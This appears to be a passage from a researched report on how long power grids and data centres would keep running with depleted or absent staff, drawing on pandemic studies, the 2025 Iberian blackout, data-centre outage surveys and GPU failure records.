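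The two studies could both be right about the same pandemic, because they mostly answer different questions. NISAC asked whether enough operators would turn up during the worst couple of weeks, while Kelley and Osterholm asked whether any coal would be left after a wave of two or three months.

The United States relies much less on coal for electricity than it did in 2008. DHS's *Pandemic Impacts to Lifeline Critical Infrastructure* (2015) put coal's share of generation at 39 per cent in 2014. By the mid-2020s it was roughly a sixth, and coal plants held enough fuel for about three to four months on average. A rail disruption lasting a few weeks would therefore be much less dangerous than in 2008, although the average doesn't show how long the plant with the smallest stockpile could run.

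Natural gas is now the largest source of electricity, at about two-fifths of generation. Most gas plants don't store fuel on site as coal plants do, so they depend on a steady pipeline supply. NISAC thought the gas supply was fairly safe because one operator can monitor many wells or pumping stations, but it was looking only a few weeks or months ahead. Over longer periods, workers have to drill new wells as the old ones decline. NISAC also wanted expert advice on how the plants that purify gas would run with fewer staff.

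Gas supply also depends on electricity, as Kelley and Osterholm pointed out, so a large blackout could cut off some of the fuel needed to end it. The switch from coal to gas has therefore made a slow fuel shortage less likely, but a sudden failure could do more harm. The switch has also left NISAC's main result out of date, because the test of power-station crews covered only coal and nuclear plants.

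### A hurricane in the middle of it

In its 2015 note, which drew on both studies, DHS judged that a pandemic alone was unlikely to disrupt the grid, and that a long interruption of fuel supplies was a risk only in extreme circumstances. It was more worried about a severe storm during a pandemic, when utilities might be unable to borrow repair crews. After COVID-19, CIGRE's *Rethinking power grid resilience*, a paper by grid engineers, raised similar concerns about fuel and extreme weather.

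NISAC warned in 2007 that a major disaster in a region already suffering from a pandemic could be too much to handle, but it didn't model that combination. *Observations on the Effects of a Global Pandemic* (Little, Roberts and Wallace, 2021) did. It simulated Category 2 and Category 3 hurricanes in an invented coastal county of 500,000 people. The model estimated wind and flooding, generated random damage to power lines, roads, water pipes and other systems, and then searched for the fastest repair schedule. The researchers ran it with all workers available, a quarter missing and half missing.

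Repairs took three times as long when workers were missing. Over many runs, losing the first quarter of the workforce added 501 outages, and losing the second quarter added only 197 more. Power and water systems needed repairs three times as often as the other systems.

This is very different from NISAC's account, in which a coal plant keeps running until 35 per cent of its staff are absent. The difference is plausible because a running power station can spare some workers, but after a hurricane every repair worker is already busy, so each absence delays repairs.

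The finding that the first losses do the most harm is less secure. In the one comparison that Little and colleagues set out in detail, repair jobs rose evenly, from none with a full workforce to two with a quarter missing and four with half missing. The model also starts to break down in storms of Category 3 and above, when the predicted number of outages no longer changes with the number of workers. That could make later losses look less harmful than they are, though the first losses also did the most harm in the Category 2 runs. The county is artificial, and the researchers chose 25 and 50 per cent to explore the limits of the model rather than to predict a real pandemic.

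### Larger losses, and permanent ones

All of these exercises cover a fairly narrow range of absence rates and durations. Fear-40 reached almost 50 per cent absence in the worst-hit places but less than 30 per cent nationally, and only for a few weeks. NERC planned for 40 per cent or somewhat more in one week. The hurricane model went up to 50 per cent and covered three days of repairs. Any claim about a grid that has lost 70 per cent of its workers, or has lost 40 per cent permanently, is an extrapolation from these figures.

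Extrapolating from short absences to long ones is particularly risky, because grids get through short absences partly by using overtime and postponing work, and neither can continue indefinitely. NISAC thought that half of the local line crews could be absent without interrupting supply, since they mostly replace poles and wires that still work. It limited this estimate to a few weeks, and crews who had died would never return to do the postponed work.

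Workers' knowledge is harder to replace than their hours. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) reported that as many as 200,000 of America's 400,000 electric utility workers would be eligible to retire within five to ten years. Much of what they knew was undocumented, and often very few people knew it. The council saw this as a serious threat to reliability, even though the industry had years to train successors. A disease that killed half of the workforce would remove as many people within months and give them no chance to pass on what they knew. The council recommended training staff to do several critical jobs, which would also help in a pandemic.

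Mass deaths would also reduce demand for electricity and keep it low. Survivors could close some power stations and combine their crews at the rest. NISAC's method leaves out this option because NISAC assessed each plant by its own staff. A grid that had permanently lost half its workers and half its customers might therefore do better than the 35 per cent cut-off implies, if the remaining workers could run the plants they were sent to.

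## How long would a grid run with nobody operating it?

None of these models goes much beyond the loss of half the workforce. Suppose everyone who runs a large grid, including the power-station crews, vanished at noon on a working day. No grid has been through this, so the evidence comes from well-recorded accidents and the judgement of people who have worked in power stations. It suggests that the grid would look normal for some hours and most of it would be dark within a day or two.

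### The first few seconds

The first equipment failure after noon would probably do little harm, because the immediate response is automatic. Say that a large power station breaks down. The other generators are heavy machines that turn in step with the grid frequency. Demand now exceeds supply, and the difference comes out of the energy of their motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Its initial rate of change is

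df/dt = f0·ΔP / (2·H·S)

where f0 is the normal frequency and ΔP is supply minus demand, which is negative in a shortfall. S is the combined rated capacity of the generators that are spinning. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their motion could supply that full capacity.

On a 50-hertz grid with an H of 4 seconds, a sudden shortfall of 5 per cent of S changes the frequency by 50 × (−0.05) / (2 × 4), or about −0.31 hertz per second. European grids begin cutting off customers automatically at 49 hertz. If nothing else responded, the frequency would reach that level in just over three seconds.

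Governors respond first. A governor is a controller that admits more steam, gas or water to a turbine as it slows down. At a common setting, a fall of half a hertz in grid frequency makes a plant raise its output by a fifth of its capacity, if it has that much to spare. If the governors can't stop the fall, automatic load shedding follows, in which relays at substations disconnect customers block by block until demand has dropped far enough.

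Protective relays disconnect a line, transformer or generator that has developed a fault or is running outside safe limits, often within a tenth of a second. This protects the equipment but can harm the grid, because a generator that disconnects at low frequency makes the power shortage worse.

The Texas grid came close to collapse in the winter storm of February 2021. Crump (2022) reports in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* that the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, relays would have begun disconnecting power stations, but operators prevented this by cutting off customers. Automatic load shedding in Texas starts at 59.3 hertz, and it wasn't triggered because the frequency stayed just above that. With nobody in the control room, the relays would have begun disconnecting power stations if the frequency had held steady.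 A slightly deeper fall might have saved the grid by triggering the automatic cuts.

### The next few hours

A central computer also sends small corrections to some power stations every few seconds, and it would presumably continue without supervision. But it can only adjust plants that are already running, and someone has to decide hours in advance which plants will run. On the day of the Iberian blackout in April 2025, Spain's grid operator called for more thermal power stations to help control voltage. According to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025), the fastest one available needed about 90 minutes to warm up and had only just started when the grid collapsed.

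Solar power makes this scheduling more urgent. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry, reports that solar panels were producing 20.1 of the 36.5 gigawatts generated in Spain and Portugal shortly before that blackout. If everyone had walked out at noon on such a day and nothing else had gone wrong, the panels would still have stopped producing at sunset. Automatic controls could have drawn more from the hydro plants, but nobody would have started the gas plants that usually take over in the evening. Load shedding would then have cut off one block of customers after another, with nobody there to reconnect them. That might have kept the rest of the grid running for a while.

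Reserves would run down too. EPRI judged that Spain and Portugal had enough in reserve that day to cover the loss of two gigawatts, or two nuclear reactors. After a loss that large, operators start other plants to rebuild the reserve. Without operators, a grid could get through its first big failure but have little or nothing left for the second.

### When demand drops suddenly

If the customers disappeared along with the operators, the grid might have too much power, because factories would stop and nobody would cook dinner. Fridges and air conditioners would still keep running, as the cartoonist Randall Munroe and the video-maker Henry Reich point out in an answer featured in Laughing Squid's *When Would the Last Light Source Would Go Out*. One contributor to *How long will an unattended power plant run?*, a discussion on the forum of the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, expected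 the surplus to bring the grid down before long.

By the same formula, a sudden surplus of 5 per cent of S would raise the frequency by 0.31 hertz per second until the governors responded. A decline in demand spread over hours is easier to handle, because the central computer can turn plants down. It can turn them down only so far, because most coal and nuclear plants have to shut down below a minimum output, and operators choose which ones to stop. Operators had to keep rebalancing the grid through the lockdowns of 2020, when demand fell much less than it would after mass deaths.

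Data centres have begun to cause sudden drops in demand. When the grid's voltage dips, a data centre's protection equipment switches it to batteries and then, if necessary, to its own generators. Many sites in one area may have similar settings and so disconnect from the grid at the same time.

A fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States led to a sudden loss of demand on the evening of 10 July 2024. Automatic switches tried repeatedly to put the line back into service, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, some nearby data centres had equipment that typically moves them to backup power after three dips in a minute. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, including 1,260 at the third dip that did not return for hours. The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes, but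 operators had to switch off capacitors to lower the voltage.

A larger case followed on 22 July 2026 in northern Virginia, where a conductor pulled loose from its fitting, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary measurements from PJM and the local utility, Dominion. Demand in Dominion's area fell 22 per cent in about a minute, from 17,448 to 13,579 megawatts. A first wave of data centres disconnected from the grid, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused more to disconnect. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM reports that its control room quickly ordered power stations to reduce output and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes. Some capacitors switched off automatically, and operators dealt with the rest of the voltage problem.

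Neither event caused a blackout, and automatic controls might have coped without operators. The data centres would have done worse. NERC found that some backup systems return to the grid automatically, but others, including those that count voltage dips, stay disconnected until someone reconnects them by hand. Unattended, a data centre could be left running on diesel after a fault lasting a twentieth of a second, even though the grid was still working.

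The danger to the grid grows with the size of these loads. In The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026), Mark Christie, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, says the system is now "at risk of being crashed from the load side". NERC counted two load drops of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025, according to POWER Magazine. PJM (2026) already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing loads and forecasts up to 30 more by 2030. In November it proposed rules that would require these loads to stay connected through ordinary faults, from January 2027 for new sites and generally a year later for existing ones. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent the regulator a separate proposal the same month. If the regulator approves PJM's rules and data centres comply, this weakness could be much smaller by 2028.

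### How long each kind of power station would last

The best-known estimates come from Una, a staff writer for The Straight Dope who had spent many months in power-station control rooms. Una was answering a reader's question about zombies, but consulted nuclear operators and pipeline experts. Coal still supplied half of American electricity at the time. The wind estimate comes from Egeke's *If all humans died, when would the last light go out?*, which retells Munroe's answer. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) covers solar panels in a microgrid, a small local network with its own batteries and controls. The figures in the table are estimates rather than test results, and they assume that no plant breaks down suddenly.

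| Type of plant | Unattended running | What would probably stop it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Unanswered alarms, coal running low | Una |
| Gas, turbine only | About 3 days | Falling pipeline pressure | Una |
| Gas, with a steam stage | 1 to 2 days | Faults in the more complex steam equipment | Una |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A problem that needs an operator | Una |
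| Hydro | Days or weeks | Equipment failure | Una |
| Wind | About 3 years | Lack of servicing | Egeke |
| Solar, in a microgrid | Days to years | Failed batteries or controls | National Geographic |

Coal plants would stop first because they need so much attention. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto conveyors, which fill bunkers inside the plant. Full bunkers hold enough coal for 8 hours to a little over a day at full output. Una also found that operators had to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. One forum contributor who had spent weeks in control rooms gave most coal plants four to eight hours, and another, a former coal-plant worker, would have been surprised if one lasted more than a day.

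The estimate for gas turbines has some support from Una's experience at a plant that ran essentially unattended for three days at a time, although operators still lowered its output at night and raised it in the morning. The gas pipelines might fail before the turbines. Una's experts thought that most pipelines would hold their pressure for only one to three days, or less if the controls and other electrical equipment lost power.

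A nuclear plant typically has enough fuel for about 500 days between refuellings. But two nuclear operators told Una that a modern plant would probably run unattended for only a few days, perhaps a week. A forum contributor with experience of naval steam plants guessed a day, because crews let some pressures and temperatures drift and correct them by hand every so often.

A reactor can shut down without help, since the control rods drop into the core when their magnets lose power, but it still needs cooling afterwards. Unstable atoms in its fuel go on giving off heat, about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full heat output at the moment of shutdown and roughly half a per cent a day later, which is 15 megawatts for a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. If outside power fails, diesel generators start automatically to run the cooling pumps, and American plants generally keep about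 a week's diesel for them. Once the diesel ran out, the cooling water could boil away and the reactor fuel could melt, as it did at Fukushima in 2011.

Many hydro plants already run with nobody on site, so the machinery can go a long time between visits, but people in a distant control centre still adjust it and send a crew when something breaks. Hoover Dam is the most durable plant in these accounts. Egeke repeats an operator's opinion that it could run on autopilot for several years, while *#JustThink…Life After People*, a student's summary of a television documentary, gives it about a year. Both figures seem to come from that documentary, and neither is a firm estimate.

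Wind and solar plants need no fuel deliveries, but most of them can only feed a grid that is already live. A contributor to *How long would electricity, TV, etc. keep going if all people disappeared?* notes that grid-tied systems shut down as soon as the grid is lost. So a wind turbine that could run for three years without servicing would usually stop on the first day of a blackout.

### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

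Most power stations have to stay synchronised with all the others on the grid, and their relays disconnect them if the frequency or voltage goes too far out of range. A fault that starts in one region can therefore shut down working plants hundreds of kilometres away.

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the grid collapsed within 27 seconds of the first major loss of generation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation for Europe's association of transmission operators, times that loss at 12:32:57, when 355 megawatts of wind and solar plants near Granada disconnected. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second after that. ENTSO-E (2025) found that the frequency had fallen to 48 hertz by 12:33:21, when the alternating-current lines to France disconnected. By 12:33:24 the whole system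 had collapsed. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, which Digital Substation gives as 100 per cent of the load in both countries.

The cause was high voltage, a kind of failure the frequency formula doesn't cover. The plants that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it up and more plants disconnected. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage further, as the fall in demand did in 2020. More inertia wouldn't have saved the grid either. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports simulations in which a higher H still left Spain and Portugal out of step with the rest of Europe.

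Spain's control room was fully staffed that day. Its operators had coils that could lower the voltage, but they switched them by hand, and at 12:32 about 42 per cent of the coils' capacity was disconnected. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect it. Steps they and their French colleagues had taken to reduce swings in power flow had also raised the voltage. The investigators recommended switching the coils automatically, which would also help an unattended grid.

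People are too slow to stop a collapse like this once it has begun. They help prevent one in the hours before, by choosing which plants will run and keeping the voltage away from its limits. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the event to a combination of many factors and describes it as the first of its kind, so it can't show how often an abandoned grid would collapse this way. But it shows that the collapse could take less than a minute, however long individual plants might have kept running.

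### Estimates for the whole grid

Una guessed that if everyone disappeared within a few hours, scattered blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours, much of the American and Canadian system would be unstable within 12, and most of it would be dark within 24. A few rural areas near hydro plants might keep their power, but after a week hardly any sites would still be supplying electricity. This estimate assumes that coal plants provide half the power.

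National Geographic also expected a blackout within about a day. It assumed that power stations without fuel deliveries would trip within 24 hours, and that the first to trip would set off a cascade. The second assumption is too strong, since grids often lose a single power station without a blackout. The article was also arguing for microgrids, and that argument is stronger if the national grid is fragile.

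The naval engineer gave the shortest estimate: a plant would last only a couple of hours if the grid around it was disturbed. Munroe and Reich expected the major grids to go down "relatively quickly" but gave no figure. Nobody seems to have published the results of removing the operators from a detailed model of a real grid.

The American grid has moved from coal towards gas since Una wrote, which should help for the first day or so, because gas turbines need less attention. But many gas plants share the same pipelines, and other plants must now replace far more solar power at sunset. A day or two is still a reasonable guess for most of the United States, though it could be much less, mainly if there is a bad fault in the first few hours. A grid that runs mostly on hydro, like British Columbia's, might last a week or more.

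Estimates of months assume that operators have some warning and that some of them survive. In Una's slower scenario, operators cut off empty districts, split the grid into islands so that one failure couldn't spread, and disabled alarms that might shut down a plant unnecessarily. Coal plants then had 45 to 60 days of fuel, which they could stretch to six months or more at reduced output, and nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more before refuelling. All of this requires crews at the plants, so it doesn't show how long an abandoned grid would run.

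### Starting again

After a total collapse, most power stations can't restart without outside power, because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity. A black start begins with the few that can, usually hydro plants or plants with their own small generators. Operators use them to energise a line, connect a little demand, start another power station, and repeat. At every step they have to match supply to demand on a tiny network where one mistake can shut everything down again. Eventually they synchronise the separately powered areas and join them.

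Spain and Portugal had help from outside. A line from France was live again at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco at 13:04. Spanish hydro plants began their black starts within the first hour, but attempts to build up islands failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring areas. Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier failures. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22, nearly 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's at about 04:00, more than 15 hours after it. In an early analysis, the German university FAU (2025) identified hydro plants, gas plants and the links to other countries as crucial to the recovery.

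Voice communications failed at some power stations and local network companies. This slowed the restart, because people in different places have to agree on each step of a black start. Solar plants that operators couldn't control also made the islands unstable. The investigators recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, and at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't rely on public telephone networks.

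An abandoned grid would have nobody to do any of this, so its first total collapse would be permanent. That collapse would probably leave few working islands. In the North American blackout of August 2003, an area of western New York with nearly 6,000 megawatts stayed live and later helped to restart the rest, but Una credits operators with isolating it in time.

If some operators survived and returned after a week, restarting the grid would be harder for them than it was for Spain's operators. Crump notes that backup batteries at telecommunications sites typically last 4 to 8 hours, and that on-site generators at critical sites have fuel for a day or two. By the time the operators returned, the gas compressors and railway signals needed to deliver fuel would have no power either.

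## How long would a data centre run without staff?

A data centre can keep running after the grid fails, but usually only for a few days. Large sites have batteries and diesel generators that start automatically. If the grid somehow kept supplying power, an unstaffed data centre could run for much longer, until its cooling or electrical equipment broke down.

### If the grid goes down

When grid power fails, batteries in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over at once and typically last 5 to 15 minutes at full load. Diesel generators normally start within a minute, and transfer switches then connect the building to them. Operators commonly keep one to three days' worth of diesel on site, though some have only about 12 hours' worth. These are typical design figures, and a site running at half load would last nearly twice as long.

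Without fuel deliveries, the generators stop when the tanks are empty. The batteries power the servers for a few more minutes, and then everything shuts down.

The automatic handover doesn't always work. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, asked organisations that had suffered major power-related outages to name up to three of the most common causes. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) report in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that 39 per cent named UPS failures, 34 per cent transfer switches and 28 per cent generators. The survey doesn't show how often handovers fail, because it leaves out the ones that worked.

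According to Donnellan and colleagues, companies built some large AI training sites quickly and with relatively low resilience, using designs like those for cryptocurrency mining, although newer sites tend to be better protected. A site without generators would stop within minutes of the grid failing. Other sites generate their own power around the clock, often from gas. Those that use gas would depend on pipelines, which Una's experts expected to hold their pressure for only one to three days.

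An empty data centre can also run out of diesel while the grid is working, because some backup systems need someone to reconnect the site to the grid by hand after a few voltage dips. How long such a site lasted might therefore depend on when a nearby power line next had a bad fault.

### People cause outages and end them

Data centre staff prevent outages, but they also cause many. In the Uptime Institute's outage analysis survey, 92 per cent of respondents said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. The most common problem, cited by 59 per cent, was staff not following procedures. In late 2025, a mistake during cooling-system maintenance at a CyrusOne data centre disabled a chiller and disrupted trading on CME's financial markets for 11 hours. In South Korea the same year, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a government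 facility, and the government permanently lost hundreds of terabytes of data.

An empty building would have no accidents like these, though earlier human errors, such as a bad installation or a design flaw, could still cause trouble. It would also have no one to end an outage. Of the publicly reported outages, 55 per cent were over within 12 hours, but with no staff, CME's systems would have stayed down.

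The Uptime Institute's wider annual survey, *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 800 owners and operators. Of these, 47 per cent reported an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. Power was the main cause of the most recent outage in 56 per cent of cases, and 89 per cent of those affected thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented theirs.

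In 2026, 53 per cent of operators surveyed already had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46 per cent a year earlier. Electrical work was one of the two areas where they most often reported a skills gap. These surveys mostly cover conventional data centres. The Uptime Institute says failures at very large AI sites are still poorly understood because most of those sites are new.

### Why repairs matter so much

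Data centres survive breakdowns by having spare equipment. In the same survey, 40 per cent of operators said their most common arrangement was one more power unit than they needed, and 44 per cent said it was a complete second set. This works well as long as someone repairs the first failure before the next one happens.

Suppose a hall needs four chillers and has five, and each breaks down once every two years on average. If technicians fix every breakdown in a day, two chillers will be out of action at the same time only about once in 73 years. If nobody fixes anything, the average time until the second breakdown is

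1/(5λ) + 1/(4λ)

where λ is the number of breakdowns per chiller per year, here 0.5. That comes to 0.9 years, or about 11 months. The breakdown rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that breakdowns are independent and that the spare always starts. Even so, it shows how a system that almost never fails with staff could fail within a year without them.

The table shows roughly how long the main parts of a data centre would run without staff if grid power held. The first four rows are engineering estimates, and the last two extend measured failure rates to a site where nobody makes repairs.

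| Part | What would go wrong | Time until serious trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water | Mains supply stops, or scale and slime build up | Hours to days without mains water, weeks to months without treatment |
| Chillers, pumps and fans | Spares run out, filters clog | Weeks to about a year |
| Liquid-cooling loops | Leaks, blockages, failed pumps | Weeks to a year or more |
| UPS and switchgear | A breaker trips or a battery fails, and nobody resets or replaces it | Months to years |
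| Network equipment | Links and switches fail one at a time | Years |
| GPUs | Faults build up server by server | One to several years for half of them |

Many data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the system has to drain some water, add fresh water and dose it with chemicals against scale, corrosion and bacteria. Automatic equipment does much of this until the chemicals run out. The fresh water often comes from a public supply, which depends on its own pumps and staff. Some newer AI sites avoid this weakness by using sealed loops that evaporate little or no water.

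Network equipment is more durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, gives figures from the Chinese company Alibaba showing that 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their nearest switch failed each month, and 0.051 per cent of those switches had a critical error or crashed. At these rates, only about 3 per cent of each would fail within five years, although one failed switch can cut off many servers.

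### Liquid-cooled racks

Cooling failures are more urgent in recent AI hardware because it produces so much heat in a small space. The most common server racks still draw only 4 to 5 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 recent GPUs can draw around 130 kilowatts. Air alone cannot carry away that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the chips.

If the heat has nowhere to go, the liquid warms at a rate of

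dT/dt = P / (m·c)

where P is the heat in kilowatts, m is the mass of liquid in kilograms and c is its heat capacity, about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree for water. Suppose a 130-kilowatt rack holds 40 kilograms of water and its flow stops. The water warms by about 0.8 °C per second, or 20 °C in 26 seconds. The liquid touching the chips would heat up even faster. If the pumps keep running but the chillers outside stop, the rest of the loop helps. With 10,000 kilograms of water shared by 20 such racks, a rise of 20 °C takes a little over five minutes.

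The amounts of water are invented, but they show the scale of the problem. The chips slow down and then switch off automatically when they get too hot, so a cooling failure won't necessarily destroy them. But someone has to repair the pump or the leak before the chips can run again.

Liquid cooling loops usually have spare pumps that start automatically, so a single pump failure should do little harm. Slower problems are harder to handle automatically. Particles can block the narrow channels in the cold plates, and the liquid needs regular testing to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. There is little public data on how long a loop would last without this maintenance.

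A reasonable guess is that a large AI data centre on a stable grid would run for a few weeks to a few months before a substantial part of it stopped. With luck, a site with sealed cooling and plenty of spares might run for a year or more.

### Two years on the seabed

Microsoft's Project Natick is the closest thing to a test of an unattended data centre. In spring 2018, the company lowered a sealed steel cylinder 117 feet into the sea off Scotland's Orkney Islands. It contained 12 racks with 864 servers and 27.5 petabytes of storage, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*. Nobody could repair anything inside until Microsoft raised it on 9 July 2020.

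Microsoft's *Project Natick* page reports that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* counts 8 failures among 855 servers, a slightly different total from CRN's. That would be a failure rate of about half a per cent a year.

Microsoft's researchers suspected the main reasons were that the cylinder was filled with nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and that nobody was there to bump into the equipment. They didn't test the two separately. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* objected that the land and sea groups used different setups, so the comparison may not be fair.

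Natick shows that ordinary servers can run for two years without repairs if their owner has planned for it, but it is a poor guide to how long a large AI site would run. It was designed to draw about 240 kilowatts, less than two of the 130-kilowatt racks would draw. Its servers had programmable chips to speed up some tasks, not dense groups of GPUs, and cold seawater surrounded the cylinder. Power and network connections came from shore, where people were still at work. Microsoft has since shelved the project.

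### How quickly GPUs would fail

The best-known figures for GPU failures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these interruptions and faults in GPU memory caused 72. The paper puts the number of GPUs at 16K. If that means 16 × 1,024, or 16,384, the yearly rate is

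(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.091

or about 9 per cent. There is a small error in Meta's table, which lists the 148 faults as 30.1 per cent of the total when they are 35.3 per cent. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably what is wrong. If the percentage were right, the yearly rate would be about 8 per cent.

With a constant fault rate r and no repairs, the share of GPUs still working after t years is e^(−rt), and half have failed after ln 2 / r years. At 9 per cent a year, that is 7.7 years. This assumes that every fault is permanent, that each fault stops only one GPU, and that GPUs don't fail more often as they age. The last assumption is optimistic over 7.7 years, since AI Impacts estimates a GPU's working life at five to seven years.

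One fault often stops a whole server. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google servers with eight GPUs and more than 100 replaceable parts, any of which can stop the machine. If every GPU fault idles all eight GPUs, a fault rate of 9 per cent a year per GPU becomes 8 × 9 = 72 per cent a year per server, and half the servers would have stopped in just under a year.

Later records give a wider range. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware of all kinds caused 78 per cent of the interruptions, and faults in GPU processors and memory caused 30 per cent. If each server holds eight GPUs, those GPU faults would affect about 3.2 per cent of GPUs a year.

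*ReviveMoE* (2026), a study of how to keep models running after a failure, cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM. Cao, Guo and colleagues (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026) ran 128 second-hand GPUs in 16 servers for a year and had to replace one GPU, five ordinary processors and two network cards. They had tested the GPUs beforehand and thrown out the weak ones.

| Record | Measured rate | Half gone if a fault stops one GPU | Half gone if a fault stops a server |
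|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GPU and memory faults | 9% of GPUs a year | 7.7 years | 1 year |
| Salpekar and colleagues, GPU and memory faults | 3.2% of GPUs a year | 22 years | 2.7 years |
| Salpekar and colleagues, all hardware | 0.66 faults per server a year | – | 1.1 years |
| IBM, assuming the rate is per server | 2–5% a month | – | 1.2–2.9 years |
| Cao and colleagues, replaced parts | 0.5 parts per server a year | – | 1.4 years |

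If each fault stops a server, all five records imply that half the servers would have stopped after roughly one to three years. The estimates agree partly by luck, because the companies counted different things.

Most of these figures probably overstate the damage, because an interruption doesn't always mean broken hardware. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting jobs after failures, cites evidence that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. If those shares applied to the Llama 3 faults, the one-year half-life for servers would rise to 1.2 or 3.6 years. Resets alone cleared 50 of the 58 incidents reported by Cao and colleagues.

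A person or program still has to notice the problem before a reset can happen. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time. But during testing, one memory error went on for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to trigger a reset.

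Cooling or power failures would probably stop an empty data centre before faults in individual GPUs did. If a cooling unit serving eight racks of 72 GPUs each failed, 576 GPUs would stop within minutes. At the fault rate in the Llama 3 training job, individual faults would take about 140 days to affect that many. A failure in the main switchgear could stop a whole building.

### Why training would stop before chatbots did

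Training a model is more fragile than running one. During training, thousands of GPUs each work on part of the same calculation and exchange results after every step. If one fails, the others usually have to stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

The Llama 3 job was interrupted about once every three hours. If the same interruptions had fallen evenly on separate eight-GPU servers, each would have had one about every nine months. A chatbot company keeps many copies of its model on separate groups of GPUs, so when one group fails, the others can take over its users. Very large models need several servers per copy, which makes each copy more likely to fail, but the copies still don't depend on each other.

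Larger training jobs fail more often. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU job would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes at that size. Recovery took up to 10 minutes, leaving 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, for useful work. They raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the GPUs into large groups, so that when one group restarted, the others could keep working.

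Software can therefore make training much less fragile, and it already handles most failures. Only three interruptions in the Llama 3 job needed significant manual work. But a job that keeps removing faulty servers eventually runs short of working ones. Some faults are hard to find. In the 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days.

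### What machines can repair

AI is already good at working out which part of a server has failed. Wen and colleagues describe a system that Google has used in more than 50 clusters for six months. It combines test results, error messages and a map of how a server's parts connect, then recommends a repair. In a trial against Google's older rule-based software, it raised the share of cases diagnosed automatically from 83.1 to 93.9 per cent for servers with Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and reduced average repair time by 18.3 per cent.

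Technicians still do the physical work. If they suspect a processor fault, they first remove and reinsert the processor, then replace it, and finally replace the motherboard. The server goes through hours of tests between attempts. If several attempts fail, an expert takes over.

Data-centre robots do a much narrower range of jobs than human staff. Robot arms have fetched storage tapes for decades, and some sites use mobile robots to patrol the halls, read gauges and look for hot spots. Engineers have also built machines that swap disks or handle network cables, because every part in these tasks has a standard shape and position. As of late 2026, no operator seems to have shown robots doing the full range of repairs on GPU servers, let alone fixing a leaking coolant pipe or replacing a chiller pump. General-purpose robots might eventually do this work in buildings designed for people.

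Many operators are also reluctant to let AI control equipment it could already operate remotely. In the *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 71 per cent of respondents would trust a well-trained AI system to analyse sensor data and alarms, but only 31 per cent would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and 16 per cent would let it reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment. An AI system with wider permissions could help a site with no staff reroute power or cooling around a fault, for as long as the site had working spares.

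## How did staff shortages affect chip production in 2020–2023?

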